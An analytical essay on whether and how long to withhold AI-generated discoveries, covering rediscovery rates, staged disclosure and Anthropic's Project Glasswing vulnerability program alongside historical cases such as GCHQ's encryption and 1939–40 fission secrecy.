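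Slow reading matters more. At the pace assumed earlier, specialists would need about a year to understand OpenAI's October batch. If nobody would have opened a certain paper until week 50, the company could withhold it for ten weeks without harming anyone. But readers start with the papers that look most important, and delaying those would do harm. Iaria and colleagues found that losing access to the top 1 per cent of research did at least twice as much harm as losing access to the top 3 per cent, and that the most productive scientists lost the most. So a company could probably avoid much of the loss by releasing its few best results promptly, if it can tell which they are.

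The most useful results may also be the ones that a cautious holder most wants to keep secret. Inventions that American officials made secret later received more than 1.5 times as many citations as typical patents from the same field and year.

People may also be able to use results sooner than before. A mathematician with a good AI model can use a theorem before understanding its proof. Other people were building on OpenAI's paper about the zeta function within days. As this becomes more common, more will be lost in a delay of a few weeks than the older studies suggest.

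So far, a delay of a few weeks seems to do little harm. The war delayed journals from friendly countries much less than those from enemy countries. The British journal *Nature* took 27 days to reach Harvard instead of 10, and the main French journal took 45 instead of 21. Scientists who relied on research from friendly countries became slightly less productive, but the decline was too small to distinguish from chance. They could still write to their colleagues abroad, which may have made up for the late journals.

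The closest precedent for a large release of AI results comes from AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In July 2021 the company put predicted shapes for hundreds of thousands of proteins into a free public database, as NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* describes. Before that, finding a single shape could take months or years in a laboratory. The predictions varied in quality and nobody had checked them one by one, so they resemble a batch of unchecked AI discoveries more than Celera's genes do.

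Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins with no previously known shape rose by 15 to 40 per cent, compared with proteins whose shape was already known. Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight* describes a laboratory studying how zebrafish reproduce. Its scientists had identified a key protein but lacked the skill to work out its shape, and would have had to wait for someone else to do it. With an AI prediction of the shape, they could plan new experiments, and they published the results in a leading journal.

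Economists disagree about where the release led researchers. Hill and Stein report that researchers shifted towards less-studied proteins, while the number of protein shapes that laboratories worked out by experiment barely changed. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, looked at 530,495 proteins and found 41 per cent more of these experiments on proteins with good predictions, but the work moved closer to what was already known. The two studies measure different things, which may explain part of the disagreement. Both found that scientists used the predictions, even though no person had derived them.

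Hill and Stein have found no sign yet that early drug development is turning to proteins with newly predicted structures. If DeepMind had withheld its database for six months, biologists would probably have lost about six months of research on neglected proteins. But nearly five years after the release, nobody could yet name a drug that the delay would have held up.

### Public-key encryption at GCHQ

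Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, withheld its discovery of public-key encryption for more than two decades, and the public may have lost surprisingly little. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to agree on a secret key, which meant meeting or trusting a courier. Public-key encryption removes that step. Each person has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and a private key, which is the only key that can decrypt it. Today this method lets shoppers safely send their card numbers to websites they have never visited.

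James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, proposed the idea of public-key cryptography in 1970. By 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks had found a practical method, and another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, worked on a related one. GCHQ kept all of it secret. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford knew nothing about this work when they published the idea in 1976, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. In 1977 three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found the method now called RSA, which The Aperiodical, a mathematics website, describes as essentially what Cocks had found four years earlier.

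GCHQ said nothing in public until December 1997, when it began to release six internal papers written between 1970 and 1987. *Going to war over prime numbers*, in Times Higher Education, reported that Diffie accepted that GCHQ had made the discovery in parallel.

Ellis's proposal stayed secret for 27 years, but others rediscovered the idea only about six years after he proposed it, and Cocks's method four years after Cocks devised it. After 1977, secrecy mainly deprived the original inventors of credit. ETHW's *Milestone-Proposal:Invention of Public-key Cryptography*, an application for a commemorative plaque, notes that by 1997 public recognition had already gone to the people who rediscovered the work.

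Even those four years may have done little harm, because hardly anyone could have used the method. Few computers were connected to one another in 1973, and online shopping was about twenty years away. According to Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, the first military device to use public-key encryption appeared only in the 1980s, long after academics had published the idea. Publishing earlier might have helped the theory more than the products. The Stanford paper created a new academic field, and researchers in it soon found methods that GCHQ does not claim to have invented. That field could have begun three years sooner if GCHQ had published in 1973.

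Secrecy may also have hurt GCHQ itself. Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret* says the agency reportedly hesitated to use its encryption method because it wasn't sure the method was secure. Academics could have helped test it. Once the subject was public, they attacked each other's proposals, and in the early 1980s they broke one of the first, which Hellman had helped invent. RSA survived their attacks, and people came to trust it. GCHQ's small staff could not have tested its method as thoroughly in secret.

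The agency also had a reason to stay silent, because its job included reading other countries' messages and better encryption would have made that harder. Any benefit from this silence came mostly in the few years before outsiders published.

The GCHQ case offers limited reassurance to anyone holding back a discovery. Little was lost because the discovery had few immediate uses and outsiders found the same method four years later. If it had been a treatment for a common disease, patients would have been waiting for it from the first day. And nobody at GCHQ in 1973 could have known that outsiders wouldn't take decades.

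## How long can a discovery be kept from others?

Withholding a discovery only keeps it from others for a while, and the holder can't choose how long. Somebody else may find the same thing, steal it, or learn from a hint that it is worth looking for. Outsiders published the idea of public-key encryption about six years after GCHQ discovered it, but one case is a poor guide to how long other secrets will last.

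### How often people find the same thing

In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton argued, in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*, that independent rediscovery is the normal pattern in science. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 discoveries that more than one person made independently. Most had two discoverers, 51 had three, and two had nine. Merton thought many discoveries with only one known discoverer would have had several if the first had not published. Scientists who learn they are too late usually drop the work, so nobody records the second discovery.

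That is a good reason to expect rediscovery, but Merton collected only discoveries that people had repeated, so his list can't show what share of all discoveries are repeated, or how soon.

Researchers have measured how quickly outsiders find software flaws that others keep secret. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, and some governments and companies keep stocks of them for spying. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a study by Ablon and Bogart for the research organisation RAND, examined more than 200 zero-days and the attack programs built on them, from a private collection covering 2002 to 2016. According to CyberScoop, a security news site, outsiders had found 0.87 per cent of a given stock after 90 days, 5.7 per cent after a year and 40 per cent after 14 years.

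In the same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris reached a much higher figure in *Taking Stock*. They studied more than 4,300 flaws in widely used software, including the Chrome and Firefox browsers and the Android phone system, and estimated that 15 to 20 per cent of them were found independently by two or more parties within a year.

Much of the gap probably comes from where the two teams looked. Ablon and Bogart compared one private collection with public disclosures. Their figure is probably too low, because Ablon and Bogart could not see a match if another spy agency had found the same flaw and also kept quiet. Ablon acknowledged in a talk that comparing several private collections would have been better, and that the results apply only to similar collections. Herr and colleagues counted duplicate reports to software makers. Many people were searching those products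 at the same time, often for a reward, so the rate for obscure software may be much lower.

The difference matters to a government deciding whether to warn a software maker about a flaw or keep it for its own use. The US makes these decisions through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws survive long enough, officials acting in good faith would rarely vote to disclose one.

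Both studies are now history. They describe a time when skilled people did most of the searching, and there were few such people.

### A simple model

A holder can turn these figures into a rough forecast by assuming that the chance of rediscovery is the same in every short period, at a rate of *r* per year. If ten rival teams each had about a 2 per cent chance a year of finding the result, *r* would be about 0.2. If a time *t* is divided into *n* short slices, the chance that no one else finds the result in one slice is about 1 − *rt*/*n*. The chance that no one else finds it in any of the slices is about (1 − *rt*/*n*)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−*rt*) as the slices get shorter. The chance that someone else has found the result by time *t* is therefore 1 − e^(−*rt*).

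| Rate *r* per year | Found after 90 days | Found after 1 year | Found after 5 years | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 (close to RAND's one-year figure) | 1.5 per cent | 6 per cent | 26 per cent | 11.6 years |
| 0.2 (within Herr and colleagues' range) | 5 per cent | 18 per cent | 63 per cent | 3.5 years |
| 1 | 22 per cent | 63 per cent | 99 per cent | 8 months |
| 5 | 71 per cent | 99 per cent | Almost certain | 7 weeks |

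The more secrets a holder has, the sooner others are likely to learn one of them. With ten dangerous results and a rediscovery rate of *r* = 0.2 a year for each, the chance that all ten are still unknown to others after a year is e^(−2), or about 14 per cent, if the rediscoveries are independent. Other ways of losing a secret, such as theft, add to the rate. If theft has a rate of 0.1 a year, the combined rate for each secret is 0.3, and the chance of losing a single secret within a year rises from 18 to 26 per cent.

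The model's weakest assumption is that *r* stays constant. Rivals find the easiest results first, so the rate for the rest tends to fall. RAND's figures show a similar pattern. A constant rate that gives 5.7 per cent after one year would give 56 per cent after 14 years, well above the 40 per cent in the study.

Better AI models raise the rate of rediscovery, *r*. If *r* starts at 0.2 a year and doubles every six months because rivals' models improve, the chance of rediscovery is 35 per cent after one year and about 89 per cent after two. If *r* stayed at 0.2, those chances would be 18 and 33 per cent. The doubling also shortens the time until the chance of rediscovery reaches 50 per cent, from about three and a half years to a little over one.

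Whoever withholds a discovery also can't always tell when someone else has made it. A rival that finds the same dangerous result may withhold it too, or use it without telling anyone. If a year passes and no one publishes the same result, that is weak evidence that no one else has found it.

### When rivals use similar AI systems

Public evidence on AI systems finding the same software flaws still consists mostly of individual cases. In May 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan tested several models on a flaw he had already found by hand in the Linux operating system. OpenAI's o3 found it in 8 of 100 runs, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found it in 3. These models are long out of date, but two companies' products could already find the same flaw if someone ran them often enough. At o3's rate of 8 per cent a run, 30 independent runs have a 92 per cent chance of finding it at least once.

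Heelan had given the models the right part of the program. When he gave o3 three to four times as much code, it found the flaw in only one run of 100. At that rate, someone would need about 250 runs for the same 92 per cent chance of finding it. Knowing where to look saved most of the work, but a well-funded attacker could do 250 runs without much difficulty.

AI searches don't always find the same things. In July 2026, two people working with AI found different bugs in Lean's kernel.

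The evidence of overlap is stronger for famous open problems. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture. It concerns two numbers calculated from a square grid of numbers by multiplying entries and combining the products. The determinant subtracts some of the products and can be computed quickly, but the permanent adds them all, which makes it far harder to compute. As Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, the theorem means that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of an *n*-by-*n* grid in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of *n*.

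For more than forty years, nobody had raised the known minimum number of steps for computing the permanent above about *n*² log *n*, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic released their proofs 3 hours and 47 minutes apart according to the same report, but more than five hours apart according to WATTBA's *Ook OpenAI publiceert mogelijk bewijs voor VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Aaronson (2026) wrote in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the techniques looked similar from what little he understood so far. 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that the proofs differ at some key steps and that Anthropic's gives a slightly higher minimum number of steps.

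Release dates are weak evidence of when a discovery was made. WATTBA reports that OpenAI's proof is dated November 6 in the company's change log, 17 days before it was published. If Anthropic's model found its proof during that time, only OpenAI had a proof for at most 17 days. A forecaster relying only on the previous 47 years without a proof, and so assuming a chance of about one in 47 per year, would have put the chance of a rival finding one within 17 days at about one in 1,000.

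The two discoveries were also not fully independent, because OpenAI's paper cites a result that Claude had obtained in October for one of its methods. Publishing a partial advance had apparently helped a rival to finish. This is normal in science, but it is a problem for anyone who hopes to release the harmless early steps and withhold the last one.

It had happened the month before too. On October 26, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis. *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* (Самойлова, 2026) describes the two discoveries as independent. According to *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (Novaknown, 2026), both companies spoke to the journal *Science*, so they may have announced on the same day because of a reporter's schedule. But both still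 had to have the result ready at about the same time.

These pairs suggest that AI discoveries come in bursts. A problem may go unsolved for decades and then come within reach of several models within a few months, because the companies train on much the same literature and improve at a similar pace. If so, when the holder's model finds a result with modest effort, rivals with comparable models are probably close behind, however long people had failed to find it.

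Some results in a batch can be kept secret longer than others, depending on how many people are likely to look for them. Any laboratory with a strong model would try to prove VP ≠ VNP, because a proof would bring fame. Far fewer will think to ask an obscure question about one enzyme, so a surprising answer to it could stay secret for years. OpenAI and Anthropic separately discovered cryptographic weaknesses, which suggests that security flaws, like solutions to famous problems, are likely to be found by others because so many people have reason to look.

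### What an announcement gives away

Before starting a search, a rival has to judge whether the search is likely to succeed. Once someone announces that they have succeeded, the rival has much of the answer, even if the announcement doesn't reveal the method.

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem shows that a rumor can be enough to start another group working on the same problem. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on it for a year with the help of AI tools. OpenAI wrote, in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, that it began work on September 1, 2026, "after hearing a rumor" that it later connected with the two men. It had a proof, checked in Lean, by September 6. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported the announcement two days later.

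The rumour came with no proof, and OpenAI evidently didn't know at first whose work it concerned. It was still enough to start a search that, by OpenAI's count, used about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments a model produces. That would cost about $6.5 million at public prices, based on Willison's estimate of $15 million for 300 billion tokens. The rumour seems to explain why OpenAI started that day, but not why it succeeded, since its unreleased model was very capable and might have solved the problem a month later anyway.

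A rumour that a rival has found a proof can be enough to make a company start its own search. Suppose a proof is worth $50 million to the company in publicity and a search costs $6.5 million. If the company thinks it has a 5 per cent chance of success, the search is worth $2.5 million on average, less than it costs. If news of a rival's success raises that estimate to 50 per cent, the search is worth $25 million on average.

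Rivals can also learn from an announcement what to look for. Most experts believed the exponential time hypothesis, so a rival might have spent its effort trying to prove it. After hearing only that it was false, that rival would have looked for a faster method of solving logic problems instead.

How much rivals learn from an announcement depends on how surprising it is. News that one company has a result changes little if every company is already searching for it, but if everyone had assumed the result was impossible, the announcement may be the most useful clue a rival could get.

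### Fission research in 1939 and 1940

Silence can also give a secret away, as it did with the atomic bomb. In January 1939 physicists around the world learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it, a process called fission. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, saw that if each split released more than one new neutron, the reaction could spread from nucleus to nucleus and power a bomb. He feared that Germany would build one first. In February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, suggesting that physicists keep their measurements of these neutrons secret, and he pressed his colleague Enrico Fermi to withhold his.

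Joliot-Curie's group did not agree. In March it published evidence that fission releases neutrons, and in April it estimated that each split releases between three and four. This one group's refusal was enough to end the effort, since the Americans no longer had any reason to hold back their own measurements and published them. Two days after the April paper appeared, the chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German War Office about the possibility of a nuclear explosive.

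The second attempt went better. From 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit ran a committee that reviewed sensitive papers for American journals and could hold them back until after the war. By 1940 the war had isolated German physicists, and American physicists were more willing to cooperate.

Szilard had already persuaded Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that pure graphite absorbs very few neutrons. Pure graphite was therefore suitable for slowing neutrons in a reactor, which could produce plutonium for a bomb. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite in early 1941 and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, probably because of impurities in his sample. The German project relied on heavy water instead, most of which came from a single plant in Norway that the Allies later attacked. If Fermi had published his figure, Bothe or one of his readers might have looked for the mistake.

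This is the best evidence that the secrecy worked, but it is not conclusive. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, realised that impurities could explain the result, and the historian Mark Walker has argued that army officials preferred heavy water because purifying enough graphite would have cost too much. Germany also never spent as much as a bomb required. Withholding the paper may have kept the Germans from building a cheaper reactor, but it probably didn't decide whether they got a bomb.

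In another case secrecy gained very little time. In May 1940 the American physicist Louis Turner wrote a paper suggesting that reactors could turn ordinary uranium into a new element that would undergo fission, and he agreed to hold it back. In July Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker proposed a similar idea to the German army. Theorists could reach the idea quickly from the same published papers, while the graphite figure required pure material and a careful experiment.

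Meanwhile, the halt in publication revealed that the American work existed. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. Early in 1942 Flerov, then a lieutenant in the air force, went to a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response and hardly any papers on fission. The leading American physicists had stopped publishing on the most exciting subject in their field, and Flerov concluded that they were working on a weapon. In April he wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a Soviet programme.

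Flerov's letter was not the only cause of the programme that began later that year, because Soviet spies had already sent reports from Britain. But Flerov had no spies and needed only to know what the journals should have contained. An AI company leaves the same kind of clue if it publishes regularly about a subject and then stops while still employing its specialists. It can make the gap less obvious by continuing to publish harmless work in that field.

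Neither Flerov's inference nor a rumour gives a rival the result itself. Some discoveries can therefore stay secret long after a hint gets out, if the remaining work needs rare materials or years of experiments. A proof or a software flaw is much harder to keep secret, since a rival with a good model can do all the remaining work on a computer.

### Theft and leaks

A thief can also skip that work. The first Soviet atomic bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed an American design that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had given to Soviet agents. The Americans had kept the design out of the journals, but they had shown it to Fuchs because they needed his help.

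Reported security weaknesses at Anthropic suggest that a determined state could get hold of a discovery an AI company was withholding, especially if staff discussed it in ordinary messages. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, reported that security testers had got into Anthropic's Slack, the service its staff use for internal messages, through flaws in other companies' software. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that an earlier leak involving Anthropic's Mythos model had shown that the company's security was not good enough to protect dangerous capabilities. Neither report describes the theft of a withheld discovery.

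People outside the companies face a further risk when they use a rival's commercial AI tools for secret work, because they have to trust the rival not to look at it. Buckmaster had put drafts on Navier–Stokes into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. In an account quoted in *anaguma's Shortform* (2024), an online thread that has run since that year, he describes asking OpenAI's researchers whether their model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. The model solved a closely related problem, but that doesn't show that either was the case.

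A secret is also more likely to leak when more people know it. If each person has a 1 per cent chance a year of leaking it, deliberately or by accident, the chance of a leak within a year is about 10 per cent with ten people and 63 per cent with 100. Bringing in more experts to check a discovery therefore speeds up the checking but leaves less time before the secret gets out.

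## How does staged disclosure work?

In staged disclosure, the holder of a secret decides in advance who will learn what, and in which order, because each expert who helps check the secret makes a leak more likely. Computer security has long used a version called coordinated disclosure, in which someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a patch, and then publishes. For a large batch of results, staged disclosure has six steps.

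1. Record the batch and secure it.
2. Sort the results by how much harm they could do and how easily people can check them.
3. Tell the people who can repair the damage.
4. Set a deadline for publication.
5. Publish an outline.
6. Publish the detail.

The largest trial of this procedure so far is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on April 7, 2026. Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was extremely good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, access to the model so that they could search their own code, but did not put it on general sale. Anthropic itself searched open-source software, which anyone may read and use and volunteers often maintain. At the start, according to Anthropic, more than 99 per cent of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, so it kept the details private.

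### Recording a secret and proving it later

A holder needs to record each result, the model that produced it and the date. Without this record, it can't tell whether a file has gone missing or settle an argument about who found something first. The record is also worth stealing, so few people should be able to open it, but this leaves outsiders with nothing to check.

A published hash partly solves this problem. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. It lets a holder prove later that it had the file, without revealing what was in it. Anthropic uses a standard method called SHA-3-512 for the flaws in Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how it works:

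1. Anthropic writes what it knows about a flaw into a file with a strict layout. The file names the software and describes the flaw, where it is and how to reproduce it.
2. A program turns the file into a string of 128 letters and digits, the hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different one.
3. Anthropic publishes the hash and keeps the file.
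4. When the flaw is safe to discuss, Anthropic publishes the file.
5. Anyone can run the same program on the file. If the new hash matches the old one, Anthropic has not changed the file since it computed the hash.

Publishing a hash is secure because nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash or to make a second file with the same hash. One entry from November 1 begins 7a7d464d009b. A reader can learn from it only the date and that Anthropic had not yet reported the flaw.

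A hash doesn't show that the result is correct, or that its holder found it first. It can also reveal a short message. If a company hashed the sentence "The conjecture is false", a rival could hash that sentence and its opposite, and see which one matched. The usual remedy is to add a long random string to the file before hashing it. Anthropic's files are probably too long and detailed for anyone to guess.

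A dishonest holder could publish hashes of two contradictory claims and later reveal whichever turned out to be true. Anthropic guards against this by never removing a hash from its public list, so the hash of any claim it abandons stays visible. The dates are less reliable. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, pointed out in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) that the list had received only two bulk updates by September 2026. Anthropic acknowledges that an entry's date comes from its own records and may be earlier than the day it computed the hash. An outsider can therefore rely only on the day the hash first appeared in public.

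In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. The hashes only partly address this complaint. They will eventually show that Anthropic didn't rewrite its findings, but until then outsiders can't tell whether a hash stands for a serious flaw or a trivial one. The list also had only 7,349 entries on November 2, about a fifth of the suspected flaws Anthropic's models had found.

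### Sorting by harm and by ease of checking

A holder with more results than it can check should start where a day of checking prevents the most harm. Suppose one suspected flaw has a 90 per cent chance of being real, would cost its victims $10 million and takes a day to test. Another has a 10 per cent chance of being real, would cost $1 billion and takes 20 days to test. Testing the first addresses $9 million of expected damage per day of work, while testing the second addresses $5 million. The holder should therefore test the first flaw before the second, even though the second could do more damage.

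Some discoveries are much easier to check than others, even within one subject. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that Mythos Preview found. Researchers could run one of them on a practice version of its target to confirm that it worked. The other, on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, would need far too much data for anyone to run, so people had to check the argument instead. The model found this attack in a week, but two researchers who were not cryptographers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Specialists might have been quicker.

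Sorting fails if the estimates of harm are poor. Claude rates the severity of every flaw it finds, and Garrity compared its ratings with those of the maintainers, the people who look after each piece of software. Among the flaws that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, compared with 51.3 per cent for the maintainers.

That comparison makes Claude look worse than it is. Anthropic reports the most serious flaws first, so Garrity's sample is mostly flaws that Claude had rated as serious. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, Claude had put only 27 per cent of its finds in the top two classes. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had examined 1,752 of the finds in those classes and confirmed 62 per cent as high or critical. That is accurate enough to decide what people should look at first, but it doesn't show how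 many serious flaws Claude had wrongly rated as minor, and those will wait longest to be checked.

### Telling the people who can repair the damage

Whoever finds a software flaw usually knows whom to tell, because each program has a maker or a group of maintainers. Telling them first lets them fix the flaw before criminals know about it. Anthropic has six outside firms test suspected flaws, judge how serious they are and write reports on the real ones for the maintainers. It also reports some flaws directly without this check, in some cases because the maintainers have asked to see everything.

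Direct reports arrive sooner but leave the maintainers to check them. Volunteers for curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Too many false alarms could lead maintainers to miss a real danger.

A holder can also give vetted experts access to the model itself. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* announced that about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries would join the project. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported that in October Anthropic gave vetted security teams wider access to its models with fewer safeguards. Such access gives a head start only to the defenders on the list. A small hospital may run the same software as a large bank and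 hear nothing about a flaw until the patch comes out.

The terms of access can make this worse. The first partners in Project Glasswing had asked for confidentiality agreements, which limited what they could tell others. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argued that no contract should prevent an organisation from warning others about urgent risks (Quartz, 2026). Tech Brew reported that Anthropic changed the agreements in May so that partners could share their findings with other companies and the public. Gottheimer was surely right, but each partner that can pass on a finding makes it harder to tell who knows about it, so a holder should probably agree with its partners in advance on what counts as urgent.

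For some results, nobody can repair the damage. If a paper would help someone make a virus, its holder can warn a public health agency but should not expect the danger to be gone after 90 days.

### How the flaws in Project Glasswing piled up

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the open-source part of the project. Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at the software company Oracle, shared the first totals with other developers. He explained in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) that "disclosed" in these totals meant reported to maintainers, not made public.

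| Flaws in open-source software | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 | Average increase in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 | About 2,730 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | About 640 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 | About 97 |

By November, the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 suspected flaws and confirmed 6,009 of them, or 94.2 per cent. They had reported 1,862 to maintainers, and Anthropic had reported another 3,225 directly. That left roughly 28,000 suspected flaws neither reviewed nor reported. Up to 4,100 confirmed flaws had also not been reported. Some of those were duplicates, or bugs that maintainers were unlikely to fix, but Anthropic says many were real and that it lacked the capacity to report them.

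Anthropic says human triage and review are the bottleneck. This explains why it reports so few of the flaws it finds, but repair is even slower. Maintainers received about 640 reports every 30 days and released about 97 patches. At that pace they would need nearly four years to fix the 4,458 reported flaws without a known patch, even with no new reports. The true backlog is somewhat smaller, because Anthropic may not know about every patch and some of the direct reports are false alarms. But maintainers were already struggling in May, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down because a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average.

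Organisations that repair their own code are much faster. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Companies using a publicly available Claude model patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says they are faster largely because open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. If so, paying people to write and test patches would probably do more good than finding another 10,000 flaws.

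VulnCheck interpreted Anthropic's figures more harshly, counting only 217 fixed flaws in the list of hashes. That was 15 more than in September, although the models had found nearly 12,000 more suspected flaws since then. Anthropic's own total of patches rose by 208 over the same period, from 421 to 629. Fixes may appear in the list later than in the running total, but Garrity had already noticed a mismatch in September, and outsiders can't tell which figure is more accurate.

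The German writer Patrick Cornelißen accepted some of VulnCheck's criticism and rejected the rest as a misreading. He also pointed out in *Glasswing* (2026) that outsiders can't count the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly patch in their own products. These could be most of the total, since The Hacker News reported in October that the whole project had verified at least 129,000 flaws. The open-source figures may understate how much good the project has done, but they are still the best public evidence of what happens when a model finds flaws faster than people can repair them.

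Delay also gives others time to find the same flaws. Garrity found 18 cases in which maintainers had released a patch before Anthropic reported the problem. In another case, the security company AISLE found a flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's internet traffic, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report, according to VulnCheck. The discoverers in these cases helped to repair the software, but a criminal would have kept the flaw secret.

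### Setting a deadline

Without a deadline, a company that hears privately about a flaw in its product can ignore it for years. Those who find flaws have usually waited 90 days before publishing, or until about 45 days after the patch if that comes sooner. Anthropic followed this practice in 2026, but its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets shorter limits for flaws Anthropic reports from January 1, 2027.

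| Situation | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|
| The flaw is critical or high in severity | Publish after 30 days, or once a patch is out if that is sooner |
| The flaw is less severe | Publish after 45 days, or once a patch is out if that is sooner |
| The maintainer is making progress and asks for more time | Allow up to 14 more days |
| Attackers are already using the flaw | Aim for 7 days, with up to 7 more if the maintainer is working on a fix |
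| The maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days | Contact an outside coordinator and keep to the deadline |
| A patch is available | Usually wait another 30 days before publishing full technical details |

A shorter limit gives outsiders less time to find the same flaw. If they find a given flaw once a year on average, the chance that someone else has found it is 8 per cent after 30 days and 22 per cent after 90.

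But with a shorter limit, more deadlines will pass without a patch. Anthropic must then either publish the flaw, which helps attackers, or hold it back, which teaches maintainers that they can ignore its deadlines. At the pace of summer and autumn 2026, more than 500 of the flaws that Anthropic reports each month would reach their deadline without a patch.

Anthropic tries to avoid this by agreeing on a manageable pace with maintainers before it sends a large number of reports. That is considerate, but the reports then wait at Anthropic instead of with the maintainers. The deadline seems to start only when Anthropic sends a report, so a flaw it hasn't yet reported has no deadline. A holder could set a second, longer deadline that starts on the day it confirms a result. It would then have to warn someone within, say, six months, however busy the maintainers were.

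If an embargo has a fixed date, everyone can see whether the holder kept its promise, but the date may arrive too soon. An embargo that ends on a condition, such as most users having installed the patch, fits the danger better but may never end. Anthropic's rules combine the two by setting a date and listing the reasons for moving it. This works only if extensions are rare enough that people can rely on the date.

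### When the outline gives away the rest

An outline warns people without giving every detail. For a software flaw, it usually names the program, states how serious the flaw is and tells users to install the patch. Users can then protect themselves while the method of attack stays private, although a clever reader may work out the method from the outline.

A patch is also an outline of this kind, because anyone can compare the program before and after the repair. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* warns that AI models are very good at turning a patch into a working attack. As a result, the time between a patch and the first attacks is shrinking. Anthropic's 30-day wait before publishing full details protects users less than it would have a few years ago, although it still holds back attackers who lack a good model.

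Software is a fairly easy case for staged disclosure. Once nearly everyone has installed the patch, the withheld details hardly matter and the holder can publish them. When a result has no patch, there is no similar point at which the holder can publish, as a dispute about bird flu research showed in 2011 and 2012.

### The bird flu papers

Late in 2011, the journals *Science* and *Nature* were considering papers by two teams of virologists. Ron Fouchier led one in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin. Each team had made a form of bird flu that could pass through the air between mammals. The natural virus, H5N1, rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those confirmed to have it.

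In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked both journals to publish the conclusions and leave out the methods. Officials would meanwhile look for a way to give the full papers to scientists who needed them. In January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to pause this kind of work for 60 days. In February the World Health Organization convened a group, mostly flu scientists and health officials, who favoured publishing both papers in full after a further delay.

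The board reversed itself at the end of March after reading revised versions of the papers. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The journals printed both in full that May and June.

The board said the revised papers did not seem to pose an immediate danger of misuse. It had also heard new evidence that the details could help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Michael Osterholm, a board member who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained afterwards that the organisers had arranged the meeting in a way that favoured publication.

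New evidence was one reason, and another was that leaving out the methods had proved hard to sustain. Nobody had a system for deciding who should receive them, delivering them safely and stopping them from spreading further. Laboratories in countries where H5N1 was infecting birds and people were among those with good reason to ask for the methods. Those countries had supplied virus samples to the rest of the world and expected to share in what scientists learned from them. American law allowed the government to classify research as secret or leave it open, but gave it few ways to restrict a paper without classifying it.

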